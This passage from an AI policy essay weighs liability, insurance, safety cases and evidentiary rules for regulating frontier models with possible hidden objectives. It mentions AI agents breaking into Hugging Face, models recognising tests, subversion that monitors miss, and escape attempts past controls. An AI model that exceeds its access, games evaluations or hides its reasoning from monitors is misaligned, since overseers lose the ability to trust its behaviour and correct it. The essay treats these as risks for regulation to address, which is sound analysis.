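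Liability can also work alongside another rule. Under Amodei's proposals, developers would remain liable under ordinary tort law even if they met all the new safety requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would still have a reason to fix problems that the required tests missed.

Liability can't fully deter the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. If it considered only its own money, it would refuse to pay $600 million for a safeguard that removed the whole risk. If the risk is human extinction, liability adds no deterrent beyond the developer's own wish to survive.

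Compulsory insurance makes some money available and gives an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are hardly any for hidden objectives. If expert estimates varied as widely as in the Hand formula example, the yearly premium for $1 billion of cover could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. A developer with a harmless model would have to pay it too, which would be much harder for a small company.

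An AI law that required more insurance than anyone would sell would amount to a ban unless the government stepped in, as Congress did for nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers in the United States would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to the sum of the two. The industry could then build reactors, but taxpayers and potential victims carried much of the risk.

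### How a safety case works, and where it fails

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose that developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

Suppose a company claims that its customer-service agent cannot delete customers' records. Its argument is that the agent can reach the database only through a program that rejects deletion commands. Its evidence is the program's code, the database's permission settings, and a log showing that the program rejected 10,000 deletion commands. A good reviewer would look for another route to the database, such as a staff password in an email that the agent can read. If there isn't one, the claim is true whatever the agent's goals are.

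A case for alignment is much weaker. During its four months at OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Together, they would support the broader claim that a model doesn't covertly work against its developer.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, records of changes to training | Reviewers may overlook a subtle incentive among many tasks |
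| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | Evaluations and red-teaming | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model hasn't attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and flagged behaviour | Monitors may have missed an attempt |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Staged attempts | Real attempts may look different |

The argument depends heavily on the claim about detectable reasoning. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it, clean tests and logs are much weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the claim may be getting harder to support.

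Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for narrower claims, such as a limit on a model's capability. They point out that safety cases work in aviation and medicine partly because engineers know many of the ways a product can fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions it operates in. Frontier AI has no comparable limits. They also discuss "control" safety cases, which argue that monitoring and restrictions would keep the risk acceptable even if a model were misaligned. The database example is one of these. For now, control is the more promising basis for the fifth redraft, although the reviewer must still ask whether a capable model could get past the controls.

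Reviewers can also accept a bad safety case for a well-understood machine. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after its safety case had failed to deal with the hazard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A developer could likewise comply with the fifth redraft by writing a long document for a reviewer who already believes the conclusion. Even if the model is harmless, a careful review takes months of work, and the restrictions that support the case make the model less useful.

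### OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ideally, OpenAI wants this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that a safety case for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

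卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would review a case. A colleague who didn't write the case writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case is valid. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't govern the deployment that the fifth redraft is about.

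Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Recording attempts is a particularly good idea because it lets a developer learn from a failed escape before one succeeds.

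David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, wants AI companies to use layers of redundancy like those in nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His warning that a model may behave well only in alignment tests applies to any safety case that relies on those tests, though he was not responding to the guidelines.

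By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these and other new requirements slow its releases. It also explains that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so OpenAI relies heavily on isolating models and now believes frontier training should happen without live internet access. An inspector could check that isolation without knowing the model's goals. The remaining weakness is that the three executives with a veto work for the company that wants to finish the training run.

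### Limiting what a behavioural test can prove in law

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state what behavioural tests can establish, and set one standard for showing that a model's capabilities are limited and another for showing that it has no hidden properties. A legislator could add this sentence to any of the five redrafts: "A behavioural evaluation is evidence of what a model did under the tested conditions, and is not sufficient evidence that it has no hidden objective." Law already limits the weight of evidence in other fields. For example, the US Constitution doesn't allow a treason conviction on one witness's testimony alone.

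This sentence would cost almost nothing, require no new technology, and stop a developer from presenting a clean test result as proof of compliance. But if the law still required proof that a model had no hidden objective, limiting the accepted evidence would turn the law into a ban.

They also propose a voluntary pilot to find out whether evidence from inside a model can help. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

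- a linear probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations
- an experiment that disables parts of the network to find which ones produce the refusals
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

An independent checker repeats all three in a secure computing environment, with a fixed budget such as one day on an H100 chip, and publishes the result even if the evidence fails.

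The checker sets minimum results in advance. One is that the probe scores at least 0.95 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A probe at exactly 0.95 would catch only about half of deceptive answers when set to flag 1% of honest ones, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The research that Seth and Sankarapu used to choose this minimum reported catching 95 to 99% at that setting. A law based on the pilot should specify error rates directly.

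The pilot isn't ready to become a legal requirement under Guha and colleagues' definition of technical feasibility, which is whether experts agree on a working solution. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that checkers could run the probes and smaller experiments today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set on the largest models. Guha and colleagues also stress institutional feasibility, and few regulators have the staff or secure hardware to repeat such experiments. Neither objection counts against a voluntary pilot, which could show what a regulator would need.

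A more basic limitation is that the pilot accepts only claims that a checker can settle with a set of test cases, such as whether the model refuses certain requests. This excludes the claim that the model has no hidden objective, so even a successful pilot would leave the original clause unenforceable. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this by advising governments to narrow the claims they demand if the pilot's evidence proves unreliable.

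### Does the verification problem defeat regulation?

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI but can't control its development worldwide. A nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas training a model looks from outside like other computing work. He adds that countries will break agreements that reduce their military advantage, and that people won't give up AI's benefits for long. He also doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work, because models have so many uses and change so quickly.

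Koonin's verification problem is about finding the developers, but the original clause fails even when the regulator knows who the developer is and has the model's weights. His claim that a bedroom can serve as an AI laboratory is much more convincing for small models than for frontier ones, which need thousands of chips. Still, he is right that a laboratory might move abroad or publish its weights. A rule on deployment can cover a foreign company that sells to local customers, but no developer could suspend every copy of a model that people had already downloaded. The first redraft would therefore need a separate rule for open models.

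Koonin's argument applies most strongly to the default ban, since developers elsewhere could continue while domestic ones waited. It hardly applies to disclosure. He would require American laboratories to keep detailed records of tests and incidents that a government body could see in confidence, though he warns that such duties can become "compliance theater". He also wants public funding for interpretability research, because better knowledge of how models work would make them easier to oversee.

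### Forcing the missing method into existence

Supporters of a strict clause can reply that laws have often required technology that companies said they didn't have. In 1970 the US Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers said they couldn't do it in time. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually granted a one-year delay with weaker interim limits, but these were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. After further delays, the hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, while Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit.

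Technology-forcing doesn't always work well. In 1990 California required 2% of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions. Regulators dropped that target in 1996 because batteries weren't good enough.

In both cases the law had to force companies to reduce a car's emissions, which officials could already measure, so they knew whether a new device worked. For a model's hidden objectives, companies would have to invent a way to measure them, and a regulator couldn't easily tell whether the method worked.

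The exam with planted objectives would be a better target for a forcing law. For example, Congress could give the largest developers until 2030 to produce an audit method that catches 90% of models with planted objectives and wrongly flags no more than 5% of models without them, and fine the developers every year if they fail. Anybody could see whether a method had met the target. The developers would have a strong reason to fund the research, and the public could use harmless models in the meantime.

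Companies might also learn to pass the exam without solving the problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven. An AI regulator has no equivalent of a road test for hidden objectives, so it would have to keep changing how it plants those objectives.

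### Review dates, sunset clauses and new methods

Any of these rules will become outdated, and legislators can prepare for this in three ways. They can set a review date by which somebody must report on the rule, but they can ignore the report. They can add a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. They can also let a regulator recognise new methods without another vote.

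A sunset clause suits a compute threshold, because the threshold becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to train better models with less computing. It is a poor fit for the default ban, because developers could wait and lobby against renewal. The ban needs to include a power to recognise tests and a deadline for deciding on each application, so that the regulator can't leave a good test unused for years. Liability needs less updating, since courts and insurers can take new evidence into account, but legislators should review the amount of insurance required as models become able to do more damage.

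A review can depend on a result as well as a date. Seth and Sankarapu list findings that would change their minds within two or three years, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without evidence from inside the model. A statute could require a review within six months of any test passing the exam, or of any model with a hidden objective passing a recognised test.

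The regulator must also be able to withdraw recognition from a test, as the FRONTIER Act would do for licensed auditors whose methods become obsolete. The law should specify what happens to models already in use when a test loses recognition. It could give developers 90 days to retest them by another method and, if none exists, allow the models to operate only under restrictions that an inspector can check. Outside researchers should be able to apply for recognition of a new test or challenge an old one, because a developer has little reason to propose a test that its own model might fail.
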